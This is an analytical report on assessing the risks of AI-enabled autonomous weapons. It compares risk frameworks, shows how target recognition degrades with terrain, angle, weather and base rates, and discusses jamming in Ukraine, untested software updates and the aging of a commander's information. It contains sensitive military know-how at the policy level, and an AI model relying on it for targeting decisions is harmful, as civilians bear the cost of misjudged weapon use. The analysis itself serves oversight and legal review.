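Ix is how much the weapon would interfere with a principle such as distinction, and it depends largely on the risk rating. Wx is the value the community places on that principle in general. Cy is how much the weapon matters in the situation for a competing interest, such as national security, and Wy is the general value of that interest. A high result favours protecting the principle and a low one favours allowing the weapon, with 1 as the natural dividing line.

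Here are four invented cases, using 1, 2 and 4 for small, medium and large values.

| Case | Ix | Wx | Cy | Wy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munition at sea | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Munition over the town | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Over the town, an hour before an enemy offensive | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| The same, in a community that values distinction less | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

The munition is acceptable at sea but not over the town. When the offensive is approaching, the result is a tie. The last community would allow the strike, although the weapon, town and hour are the same as in the row above. The formula makes this disagreement visible but can't be used to determine whose values are right.

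Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign any numbers, because states have no agreed rules or shared view of how risky these weapons are, and any values would be contentious and could look arbitrary. Some principles may not be comparable. Blanchard and colleagues would leave the decision to a varied forum that includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations. They admit that even defining the community whose appetite for risk counts is hard. A country that exports munitions and a country under bombardment would presumably choose different weights.

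The formula also raises a legal difficulty, because proportionality involves weighing harm against advantage, but distinction applies however great the advantage. Blanchard and colleagues intend the formula for setting weapons policy, and they hold that a low result never eliminates the principle. Even so, a commander should not read a result of 0.5 as permission to attack.

The method produces no verdicts without agreed values, and Blanchard and colleagues do not apply the full method to an actual weapon. Others are still working on practical methods, including the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), whose project *Ethical Risk Management for AI-Enabled Weapons* runs from January 2025 to June 2028.

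### Panwar's five levels

A simpler method avoids probabilities. Ravi Panwar, in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024), sorts AI-enabled systems into five levels of risk: unacceptable, high and medium for weapons, and two lower levels for decision-support systems. Panwar, a retired Indian lieutenant general, judges weapons by five characteristics:

- whether the decision cycle runs on one platform, across a network or in a swarm
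- whether the weapon is partly autonomous, fully autonomous or still learning in use
- whether it is non-lethal, lethal or designed to seek out people
- whether it can attack or only defend
- whether it is nuclear

The five characteristics can be combined in 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 ways, which Panwar reduces to ten classes by letting some characteristics override the rest. For example, a fully autonomous weapon normally poses a high risk, but the risk drops to medium if the weapon is purely defensive and becomes unacceptable if the weapon is nuclear, seeks out people or keeps learning in use. Most partly autonomous weapons pose a medium risk.

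Panwar tried the scheme on more than 25 existing systems and seven notional or generic ones. He rated Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, as medium risk and Turkey's Kargu-2 attack drone as high. The Kargu-2 was reported to be able to recognise faces and hunt particular people, which would move it to unacceptable, but others later refuted those reports. Panwar notes that outsiders cannot see how autonomous a weapon is and that its operators can often change this in software, so only the developer or user may know the true level of risk.

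In the scheme's own published test results, the five characteristics do not determine the risk rating on their own. The XQ-58 Valkyrie and a drone swarm that Israel used against Hamas have identical entries for all five: swarm, fully autonomous, lethal, offensive and non-nuclear. But the Valkyrie is rated high risk and the Israeli swarm medium, because Panwar places the Israeli drones among the sensors and weapons of a network instead of with the swarms.

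The rating reflects the operating environment mostly through an assumption about where weapons are used. Defensive weapons get a lower rating partly because armies usually use them over their own territory, where they have reason to protect civilians. A loitering munition gets the same rating at sea as over a town, and Panwar relies on the rules of engagement to account for the difference. Deployment timing does not affect the rating.

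Panwar's model includes interaction only among systems on the same side. He regards large networks as risky because they are complex, and swarms because their collective behaviour is hard to predict. The model leaves out "grey zone" operations, which fall between peace and open war and take place in areas such as international waters, so it does not cover the patrol boats in the strait. He identifies accidental escalation as the main AI-related risk in such operations.

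### Risk to mission and risk to force

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of Project Maven, took part in unofficial international talks that revised these levels. In *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems*, Shanahan writes that the new version also includes whether a weapon's effects are reversible. Assessors should take account of how urgent the situation is, how ready the technology and its users are, and what the armed forces would lose by not using the weapon. He also calls on them to consider cascading effects and unexpected behaviour. He gives no rule for turning these factors into a level, so two officers could still rate the same deployment differently.

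US commanders already use two other measures when they consider deploying a weapon, with or without AI. Risk to mission concerns how much the weapon would help the mission succeed, or how much its absence would endanger the mission, taking into account human harm, material losses and financial cost. Risk to force concerns whether using or not using the weapon would make harm to American and allied personnel more or less likely.

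Both measures include the danger of not deploying the weapon, which the severity matrix omits. Suppose a commander has to stop enemy trucks in the town and can send either the munition or a foot patrol. The munition might reduce both risks, since it could arrive sooner and would keep soldiers off the street. But neither definition includes risk to civilians, which the US armed forces address separately through legal reviews and rules of engagement. A deployment could therefore score well on both measures but be rated an extreme risk to civilians on the matrix.

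Neither measure has a category for interaction with other AI systems. A friendly AI system that might fire on allied aircraft would count as a risk to force, and enemy software that could fool the munition would count as a risk to mission. Escalation is easier to miss, because a strike can achieve its mission without any friendly deaths that day and still provoke a wider war.

### Attacks on AI systems

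*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) describes a way to estimate the harm to civilians when the target of an attack is also an AI system. The model is an ontology, which is a set of concepts and relationships that a computer can reason about using written rules. It records the type of effect, from disrupted services to physical destruction, and the duration, spread, severity and likelihood of each effect.

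Maathuis and Cools work through an imaginary cyberattack on an enemy decision-support system. The system shares computing infrastructure with civilian hospitals and emergency services, so malware could disrupt them as well. One rule flags a risk of collateral damage if the target's data quality score is 0.5 or lower, a sign that its military and civilian data may be poorly separated. The score is 0.45, so the rule applies. Another rule calls for measures to limit the damage if its probability is at least 0.75 and it is rated "severe". The probability is 0.81, so the model calls for measures such as delaying the malware until someone can temporarily disconnect the civilian systems.

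An investigator could later trace the advice to the values that triggered it, which is harder with an officer's overall impression. The values are less well supported, because Maathuis and Cools do not derive the 0.81 or justify the thresholds. A severe harm with a probability of 0.74 would not trigger the second rule, but a serious harm with that likelihood would be an extreme risk in the matrix of Blanchard and colleagues.

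This model requires assessors to examine connections between systems more closely than the others do. They have to trace which other systems depend on the target, whether or not those systems use AI. In the worked case, however, Maathuis and Cools consider only the damage to shared civilian services, not what the enemy might do with a decision-support system that the malware has damaged but not disabled. Enemy officers who kept trusting its recommendations might shell the wrong part of the town.

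## How does the operating environment change the risk?

The hypothetical loitering munition mistakes one civilian object in a hundred for a target both at sea and over the town, but real error rates vary with the surroundings. The surroundings also affect how many civilians are within reach and how likely someone is to notice a mistake in time to stop it. To compare two places, an assessor needs to describe each in more detail than "sea" or "town".

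### What to record about a place

The domain (air, land or sea) is the easiest part of the operating environment to record. It matters mostly because it affects what else a weapon will encounter. An incoming missile's speed and heading distinguish it from almost any civilian aircraft, and a frigate is easy to pick out on open water, but targets on land share roads and buildings with civilians. The domain is only a rough guide, though, since a fishing ground can be more crowded than a desert.

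Clutter is anything that hides a target or resembles one, such as trees, rubble, parked lorries or waves that reflect radar. It gives the software more chances to make a false match. Bad weather hides details that might reveal the mistake. It also reduces how far the crew can see, which leaves them less time to call off an attack. Both clutter and bad weather can also make the software fail to recognise real targets. That may spare civilians or lead the army to send a heavier weapon, so the assessor should record false matches and missed targets separately.

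The record needs to include how many civilians are present at the hour of the attack and some account of how they behave. An evacuation lowers the number but can make the people who stay harder to predict. They may travel at night, or drive close to a military convoy because the army keeps that road open. Software that treats unusual movement as a sign of hostility will probably be least accurate among frightened people.

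Jamming drowns out radio signals with noise and can disrupt navigation and the crew's link at the same time, as in the example of compounding. Deception interferes with target recognition. An inflatable tank in an empty field may protect civilians by using up a munition, but the same decoy beside a house draws the munition toward the house.

Whether a person can intervene depends on communications, and recording only that a weapon "has a radio link" is too vague. A link might carry a stop command but no video, so the operator could stop the attack but would have no way of knowing when to. Hills and tall buildings can block a signal even without enemy action. The record should also state whether the weapon turns back, crashes or carries on when the link fails.

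### How recognition fails in a new place

A trained model can pass its tests and then fail somewhere else without any fault in its code. Distribution shift often does its damage like this:

1. Engineers collect labelled images of vehicles from a few sites.
2. Training adjusts the model towards whatever separates the labels in those images. If most of the tanks stood on grass and most of the trucks on gravel, the grass can help as much as the shape of the tank.
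3. The engineers test the model on images they held back from the same collection. The grass and gravel are still there, so the score is high.
4. An army takes the model to a place where trucks stand on grass. The background now points to the wrong answer.
5. The software still outputs one of the labels it knows, sometimes with high confidence.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how a change in surroundings affects vehicle recognition in synthetic aperture radar images, which are made from radar echoes by day or night. A network learned to tell apart 40 models of civilian vehicle in images taken on sandstone and bare soil. It identified 96.8 percent of vehicles correctly in new images from those sites, but only 22.8 percent in images from a factory, a city and woodland (guessing would give 2.5 percent).

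Shaya then trained a network on images with the vehicle blanked out. It scored 75.6 percent at the familiar sites and 6.9 percent at the new ones. A network given only the vehicle did better at the new sites than one given the whole image (30.8 percent), so the background had been lowering the second network's score. Most of the loss remained, so the background was not the only problem. A similar shortcut exists for military vehicles. On a standard set of ten types, a network scored 73 percent with the vehicle removed.

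The 22.8 percent result suggests that a high score in a familiar environment is a poor guide to performance in an unfamiliar one. It does not predict how often a munition would hit the right vehicle, because telling 40 civilian vehicle models apart is harder than telling tanks from cars, and confusing two makes of van need not endanger anyone.

Viewing angle has a similar effect. When the radar's downward angle differed by 15 degrees from the nearest angle in training, average accuracy was 57 percent. It was 39 percent at a difference of 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Flying a weapon higher than in trials can therefore change its operating environment, even over the same street.

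Another of Shaya's experiments is more worrying for civilians. The network was trained on images of 30 vehicles at the test angle, but saw the other ten only from different angles. With a 45-degree gap between their training and test angles, it recognised those ten only 9 percent of the time and mislabelled nearly 90 percent of their images as one of the 30 vehicles. An army is likely to have good images of enemy tanks from many angles but few of local farm machinery. Shaya did not test that case, but the result suggests that the software might label the machinery as tanks. Shaya proposes sending an image to an analyst whenever the gap in angle is large, which is sensible but requires a working communications link.

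Weather can impair target detection as much as terrain can. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, trained detectors on aerial images of a simulated city. They scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found. The score of a detector trained in clear weather fell from 0.68 to 0.41, 0.31 and 0.15 in three tests with mixed weather. Detectors trained in a single kind of bad weather did better but still scored only about 0.32 in the hardest test. In that test, rules for discarding doubtful detections raised the clear-weather detector's share of correct detections from 16 to 54 percent. Such rules could protect civilians, but the detector still found only 13 percent of the objects, which could leave a weapon that relied on it nearly useless.

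Changing the sensor or the image collection also affects how well detectors work. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), drone detectors trained on one collection of thermal images had average scores from 0.03 to 0.71 out of 1 on other collections. They repeatedly mistook aircraft for drones, and a camera's automatic contrast adjustment could make a detector suddenly lose its target.

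Most of these results come from civilian objects or simulations. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detectors, all trained on civilian images, on new footage of tanks, armoured vehicles, cars and people filmed in France and Norway. The detectors only had to find each object and label it "person" or "vehicle", but the best average precision, a measure that reflects both misses and false alarms, was 29.3 out of 100. For small objects seen from the air, no detector scored above 10 on a stricter version of the measure.

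Extra training on civilian drone footage raised one detector's score on aerial images from 17.5 to 27.1 but cut its score on ground-level images from 26.9 to 18.9. An update that improves a model for one environment can therefore make it worse in another. Some of the low scores are lower than they should be, because a detector lost marks for drawing a box that left out a tank's gun barrel. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. They did not train any detector that way, so their results show that detectors perform badly without such training but not how much it would help.

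The loss is sometimes smaller. *SULAND v2* (2026) compared detectors for landmines lying on the surface, and all of them did worse under changed conditions, but the score of the least affected one fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. Engineers can also recover part of a loss by adapting a model to the new area. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, improved aerial vehicle detection by 4 to 23 percent this way. Because the loss varies, an assessor can't reduce a manufacturer's score by a standard amount, and someone has to test that model in conditions like the intended ones.

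### When targets are rare

Where targets are rarer, a larger share of the objects that software identifies as targets are false alarms, even if its error rates stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes "label shift", in which the mix of classes changes but each class looks the same as before. Moving a weapon from a battlefield to a town is an example, because a smaller share of the vehicles there are military.

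Suppose a recogniser flags 95 percent of military vehicles (its sensitivity) and leaves 95 percent of civilian ones unflagged (its specificity). The table shows invented results for 10,000 vehicles.

| Military vehicles present | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
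| 10 | 9 or 10 | about 500 | 2% |

When one vehicle in a hundred is military, only 16 percent of the vehicles flagged as military actually are, so a munition that dives at the first flagged vehicle will probably hit a civilian one. Tests on a range with equal numbers of tanks and trucks do not reveal this risk.

For 95 percent of flagged vehicles in the town to be military again, the developer would have to raise specificity to about 99.95 percent, or one false alarm per 2,000 civilian vehicles. The developer could instead add a second sensor. Each flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by 19 (0.95 / 0.05). One flag turns odds of 1 to 99 into 19 to 99, which is the 16 percent in the table, and a second turns them into 361 to 99, or 78 percent. This works only if the two sensors make independent mistakes. Smoke may blind both, and a good decoy may match a military vehicle in both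 shape and heat.

### UNIDIR's scenarios

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has published scenarios for working through such differences before a war. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) describes two fictional wars. In one, the states Alpha and Beta fight each other in ten land, eleven naval and eight air scenarios. In the other, Alpha fights an armed group.

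Each scenario has a narrative, a mission with defined targets, possible roles for an autonomous weapon and a list of legal questions. It also has a table of variables, such as the reliability of intelligence, the presence of civilians and the weather, each with a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version. Users add their own weapon and rules of engagement, draw their own legal conclusions about the baseline scenario, then change one or more variables and assess it again.

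Two scenarios from the war between Alpha and Beta show how much the setting matters. In Land-105, Alpha has to protect a supply road that farmers and displaced people also use. In NAVAL-203, Beta's missile boats wait among reefs and islets to ambush three of Alpha's warships.

| | Land-105 | NAVAL-203 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Infantry who threaten the road | Warships or missile boats |
| Civilians, favourable | Traffic temporarily reduced or diverted | No civilian vessels |
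| Civilians, adverse | Continuous traffic | Several fishing boats always present |
| Identification, adverse | Armed personnel look like civilians | Waves and islets degrade the radar |
| Other difficulties | Short distances, dust and vegetation | Narrow channels, sailors in the water |

Even in the favourable version of each case, the road may have some civilian traffic, while the channel has none. At sea, the weapon mainly has to establish what an object is, and better radar would help. On the road, it has to establish who people are and whether they pose an immediate threat, which a sharper image may not show. But the first strike at sea can change the environment for the second, because sinking a boat may leave shipwrecked sailors in the water, whom the law protects.

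Keeping "uncertain" separate from "adverse" is useful, because an assessor who doesn't know whether civilians are present can't just enter "none". But neither scenario has a variable for jamming or for the link to the operator. An urban scenario in the same collection includes electronic interference, and the guide lets users add variables, so a team assessing the road should add jamming and the operator link.

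### Objects that are military by nature

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes a treaty that would set general limits on autonomous weapons rather than leave everything to case-by-case judgement. States would use these weapons only against objects that are military by nature, never against people, and only where civilians and civilian objects are absent. These limits are not existing law.

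Tanks, military radars and warships are military by nature. Other objects become military objectives through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and returns to civilian service before the strike, and the bus looks the same throughout.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains why the operating environment matters more for autonomous weapons. These weapons strike whatever their sensors match to a general profile, such as a shape or a heat signature, so the commander has to consider every possible match beforehand. This is easier when the profile describes a radar than when it describes a bus. According to the ICRC, armed forces already use these weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships,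 away from civilians and under human supervision.

People's status can change even faster, because a soldier may surrender or be too badly wounded to fight by the time the weapon arrives. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them. The UN expert group's draft of December 2025 included a restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature, but the draft report that the group considered in August 2026 omitted it. The ICRC asked the group to restore it.

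*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes a strong case for wider use. It starts from the premise that the rule of distinction governs how people use weapons and does not rule out existing autonomous ones. Schmitt (2013) similarly distinguished a rifle, which is lawful even though a soldier can shoot a civilian with it, from biological weapons, which are unlawful even against soldiers. An autonomous anti-tank weapon that might mistake heavy construction vehicles for tanks could still be lawful to use near them if destroying the enemy's armour is critical, no available weapon is more discriminate, and the expected civilian harm is not excessive.

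The argument extends to people, since software could recognise uniforms in a war between uniformed armies. It can also recognise surrender, which the law requires soldiers to express clearly, for instance by dropping their weapons and raising their hands. The wounded are harder to identify, but the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. A pilot often can't tell whether a soldier in a trench is still able to fight, and that doesn't make air strikes on trenches unlawful. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, goes further, arguing that experienced operators with suitable controls could use these weapons to improve compliance with the law.

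This argument is persuasive against the idea that any possibility of error makes a weapon unlawful. It is less useful for deciding what commanders can safely do, because they have to predict the errors. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* treats a reliable system's mistakes as fairly predictable, but the results on terrain, angle and weather suggest that a system can be reliable on one site and unreliable on the next. The same doubt applies to recognising raised hands through smoke. The comparison with pilots establishes only that attackers may lawfully fail to see a wounded soldier, which does not make the soldier any safer.

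The ICRC's limit on objects deals with those whose status changes, but not with software that mistakes a digger for a tank. If one heavy vehicle in a hundred is a tank, 84 percent of the vehicles that the recogniser in the table identifies as tanks will be something else, even under a rule that permits attacks only on tanks. The separate limit on use where civilians are present does more to address this problem. Being at sea doesn't make an object "military by nature" either. In another UNIDIR scenario, a merchant ship may be carrying weapons, humanitarian aid or both, and no one can tell which from its hull.

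### Jamming in Ukraine

Limits that depend on human supervision are hardest to keep where the enemy can cut the link between operator and weapon. Ukrainian drone pilots often lose the signal shortly before impact, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* relays his account of the remedy, "target lock", in which the pilot marks a target on the video and software can complete the attack if the link fails. The TAF Drones module does much the same job. Steep dives can also break a satellite connection without any jamming.

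*Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) describes drones that people still fly but that neural networks steer over the last stretch. Under the ICRC's definition, locking on to a target that a person has already chosen does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. But the pilot loses the chance to change their mind. A drone at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 280 metres in ten seconds, and if a civilian car pulls up beside the target in that time, nobody can divert the drone. A drone that loses its pilot and has no target lock may be worse, since it could come down anywhere.

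The danger grows as software takes over earlier in the flight. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with drones hidden in trucks. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* reports Ukraine's account that some of the drones lost their signal, continued along planned routes using AI, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected a target. Military aircraft parked on an airbase are a more favourable case than a truck on a public road, because they are distinctive, military by nature and usually away from civilians. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes an expert who warns that an error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops. UNIAN reports that, besides resisting jamming, Ukraine hopes autonomy could eventually let one person direct many drones, which would help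 its smaller army but leave less attention for each drone.

Defenders put jammers around what they most want to protect, including cities. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, the Ukrainian adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says that jamming over Kyiv stops Russian Shahed attack drones that rely on satellite navigation or radio, but that autonomous ones still hit the city. A drone that navigates by itself doesn't necessarily choose its own target, but attackers gain most from autonomy where jamming prevents a crew from watching the street. As jamming loses some of its effect, defenders may turn to decoys, which LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) discusses. Decoys make targets even harder to recognize.

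Jamming also makes it harder to judge how well a drone's software works. When jamming cuts the video, the crew may never learn what the drone hit. The strikes an army can watch and assess are therefore mostly the easier ones, made where there was less jamming.

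## How do the moment and length of deployment change the risk?

An assessment of the munition over the town can go out of date if engineers change the weapon's software, a quiet border becomes a standoff, or a family drives into the street after the launch. These changes occur on three separate timelines. The development timeline covers testing and later updates. The conflict timeline runs from peacetime through crisis to open war. The mission timeline runs from when a crew activates the weapon until it strikes.

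### Fielding before testing is complete

The US Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, tells officials in its January AI strategy to approach risks "as if we were at war". The department wants troops to get the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of public release. Its strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove and creates a board that can waive any requirement Congress has not written into law. The department argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but offers no casualty figures or other evidence for that comparison.

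The Pentagon had already cut staff at the office that independently checks whether new weapons work. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office in May 2025 to reduce its civilian posts from 126 to 30, though staffing was back up to 45 by September. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. It oversaw 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on one fast acquisition route.

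The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The remaining staff describe having more programmes to cover, some in fields they do not know. One of the gaps is electronic warfare, which is worrying given the amount of jamming in Ukraine. GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not confirm any case of this.

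AI software has meanwhile come into heavy use. US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model through the Maven system to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. That is about one every minute and a half. The article argues that rushing evaluation can defeat its own purpose, because operators who don't know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and work around it.

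### When an update makes an approval stale

Test results describe only the version of the software that was tested. Anduril's YFQ-44A, an uncrewed combat aircraft in development for the US Air Force, has flown with two autonomy programs and switched between them in the air, as Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests* reports. The aircraft looks the same under either program, but a reviewer who has studied its behaviour under one knows little about how it behaves under the other.

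Such changes can be quick. On another test aircraft, one of the same two programs went from bench testing to flight after a single day of testing, according to a company statement quoted in Taylor (2026), *Mission autonomy software flown on autonomous testbed by Northrop Grumman, Shield AI*. Fast changes are part of the purpose of such trials, but in combat the enemy may make them necessary. Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario in which enemy crews put tyres on their tanks and the attackers' sensors stop recognising them, so the attackers need a software update, possibly within hours.

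The update would train the model to recognise tanks covered in tyres. It might also make the model more likely to mistake a lorry carrying scrap tyres for a tank, and testers would need time to find that out. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeated updates for one setting can also make a model perform worse elsewhere, even in places that its training covered. An army that moved the weapon to a new front could then be using a model updated mostly with combat data that is irrelevant there.

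An update requires another legal review if it makes the weapon "new" under Article 36. Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it* argues that a change in how a system selects or engages targets can make it new. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) looks for guidance in the review of cyber weapons, which also change after approval. Crews may need retraining as well. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a few participants in the UN talks wanted the text to require retraining after modifications.

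Armed forces could decide before a war starts how much checking each kind of software update needs. A corrected map might need only a quick check, a lower threshold for declaring a match might need a retest on civilian vehicles, and a new recognition model might need a full review. Otherwise, the people who need an update that same day will also be the ones deciding whether it is minor.

### A warning shot on the border

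Soldiers fire warning shots to make someone stop or turn back. The AI border patrol that Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine mistakes these shots for an attack.

The patrol's sensors register a flash, a bang and a bullet landing nearby, as they would in an attack. A sergeant might know that the soldiers opposite fire into the air whenever a shepherd strays across, and could take cover or telephone their post. If the software is instructed only to return fire when fired upon, it shoots. The soldiers opposite can't tell whether a government ordered this, and they now have wounded comrades, so they shoot to kill. From then on the patrol really is under attack, so an investigator who read only the end of the log would conclude that the software fired in self-defence.

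The same software creates different risks at different points in a conflict. In a hypothetical case, it might classify 10 percent of warning shots as attacks.

| | Calm | Standoff | Open war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shots near the patrol each month | 1 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Share that are warnings | 98% | 80% | 10% |
| Warnings answered with fire each month | 0.1 | 2.4 | 10 |
| Likely political result | An apology | Possibly a war | Little change |

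The patrol makes the most mistakes in open war. Those mistakes may still kill people, but they can't start a war that is already under way. In the standoff, there is a 92 percent chance of at least one mistaken reply in a month (1 − 0.92³⁰), when each government half expects the other to attack. If software also controls the opposite post, the exchange of fire may be over before anyone can intervene.

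A government could order an AI patrol to hold its fire or withdraw during a standoff. Giving that order to a machine is easier than giving it to soldiers, because losing the machine costs only money. But the government would have to change the patrol's orders when the crisis began, and change them back if war broke out.

### Delegating authority in advance or under attack

When commanders delegate authority by letting a weapon fire without further approval, the timing affects what they can know. If they decide in advance, they have time to study maps, consult lawyers and consider alternatives, but the attack is still hypothetical, and the permission may remain in force after the situation that justified it has changed. If they decide under attack, they know that the threat is real and that people may die if they delay, but they have little time to think and may accept whatever option is already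 on the screen.

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, imagines small drones that protect a unit from above by flying into enemy drones and aircraft. An operator supervises them on a tablet. If the enemy attacks or is about to overrun the position, the commander could let the drones run unsupervised so that the operator can join the fight. Deveraux argues that chaotic situations require less certainty about targets than planned strikes do, whoever controls the weapon.

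This is reasonable for a unit about to be overrun, especially when most of the targets are drones. Fewer precautions are feasible under fire, although the ban on attacking civilians still applies. It is much less reasonable on the border, where the uncertainty is whether an attack has begun. If a commander authorises the patrol in advance to fire "when attacked", and the software decides what counts as an attack, the commander has in effect let the software decide whether to start shooting. An advance order should name a person to confirm the attack and state when the authority to fire expires. Deveraux is less specific about when supervision must resume than about when it may loosen.

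### How the commander's information ages

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes target selection as staff narrowing a pool of candidates in stages, on operational, legal and other grounds. With an autonomous weapon, the last stages take place after launch. The strike may come hours after the commander last saw the street empty, and people may have entered it by then.

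Suppose civilians enter the area at random, at an average rate (λ) of one every two hours, or 0.5 per hour. If we divide a time t into n very short slices, the chance that nobody arrives in one slice is about 1 − λt/n. The chance that nobody arrives in any slice is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λt) as the slices get shorter. The chance that at least one civilian arrives during t is therefore 1 − e^(−λt).

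| Time since the commander last saw the area | Chance that a civilian has arrived |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8% |
| 30 minutes | 22% |
| 1 hour | 39% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 6 hours | 95% |

The munition is less likely to kill someone on a shorter flight. If it mistakes one arrival in a hundred for a target, the chance of a wrongful strike is about 3 percent over six hours and less than 0.1 percent over ten minutes. The risk that a strike on a real target will hit bystanders depends on who is there at that moment. If civilians stay for half an hour on average, the chance that at least one is present levels off at about 22 percent as the flight gets longer.

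The rate is invented, and real arrivals are less regular, partly because families travel together. A munition launched over an empty square at five in the morning may still be circling when the market opens.

The formula can also give a time limit. To keep the chance of an arrival below 5 percent, the commander would need to check this area again after about six minutes. The limit would be 31 seconds on an evacuation road with six arrivals an hour, and about two and a half hours on open sea with one vessel every two days. A manufacturer therefore can't set one safe flight time for every place. A live video feed could solve much of the problem if someone were watching it and could still call off the strike.

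Information about the target also becomes less reliable with time. Deveraux describes a 1980s version of the Tomahawk missile that flew towards the estimated position of an enemy ship and then searched for it by radar. A ship doing 30 knots could be anywhere within 28 kilometres of its last known position after half an hour, and within 56 kilometres after an hour. Doubling the delay quadruples the area to search, and probably the number of other ships in it. The US Navy never fired this missile at an enemy. Another American weapon, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, passed its tests but never entered service. Deveraux cites Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who attributes the failure to field it to fears of unintended strikes, especially as the search area or the mission grew.

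Faster decisions can reduce this risk. In a 2026 exercise in Morocco, an American officer told CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) that a decision which might once have taken two or three hours had taken three minutes. At the arrival rate above, the chance of a civilian arriving before the decision is made would fall from between 63 and 78 percent to under 3 percent. This benefits civilians unless the staff had been using those hours to check who was in the building.

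### Deveraux's framework

Deveraux wants the US armed forces to decide before launch when, where and for how long a commander may use an autonomous weapon. He thinks the debate about keeping a human "in the loop" focuses too much on the final seconds. In his view, humans are always in the loop if it is defined broadly enough, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and choose the place and time. US policy requires "appropriate" human judgement but does not specify what that involves for commanders. Deveraux would define it through four pillars.

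| Pillar | What it requires | Who decides | What could trigger a new decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Operators and planners train on the weapon and pass simulated missions | A body in charge of doctrine and training, such as the Army's Fires Center of Excellence | An update that changes how the weapon behaves |
| Authority | A commander with release authority approves a plan by trained staff | A division or joint task force for the most controversial weapons, deep in enemy territory; a brigade or battalion for others | A mission outside the theatre or weapon type that the authority covers |
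| Restrictions | Orders set flight paths, engagement areas, target types and how long the weapon may run without human contact | The department sets broad limits and the commander refines them | An expired time limit, a change of area or a new phase of the operation |
| Accountability | Units report and investigate unintended strikes and share the lessons | The commander answers for the mission; investigators look for the cause | An unintended strike or unexpected behaviour |

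The last column is an inference, because Deveraux gives no explicit rule for reopening a decision. He says US policy requires a weapon that can't finish its mission within its limits to get new guidance from an operator, return to base or self-destruct. This requirement may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the policy, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*.

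The limit on time without human contact is the most useful part of the framework for the mission clock, but Deveraux doesn't say how to set it. A commander could start from the arrival rate in the area. On the conflict clock, Deveraux warns that keeping release authority at the top would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon. But a battalion's mistake in a standoff can also have strategic effects, and he accepts restrictions where an unintended strike could have them. The framework covers the development clock least, because certification applies to people and would not by itself catch a bad update.

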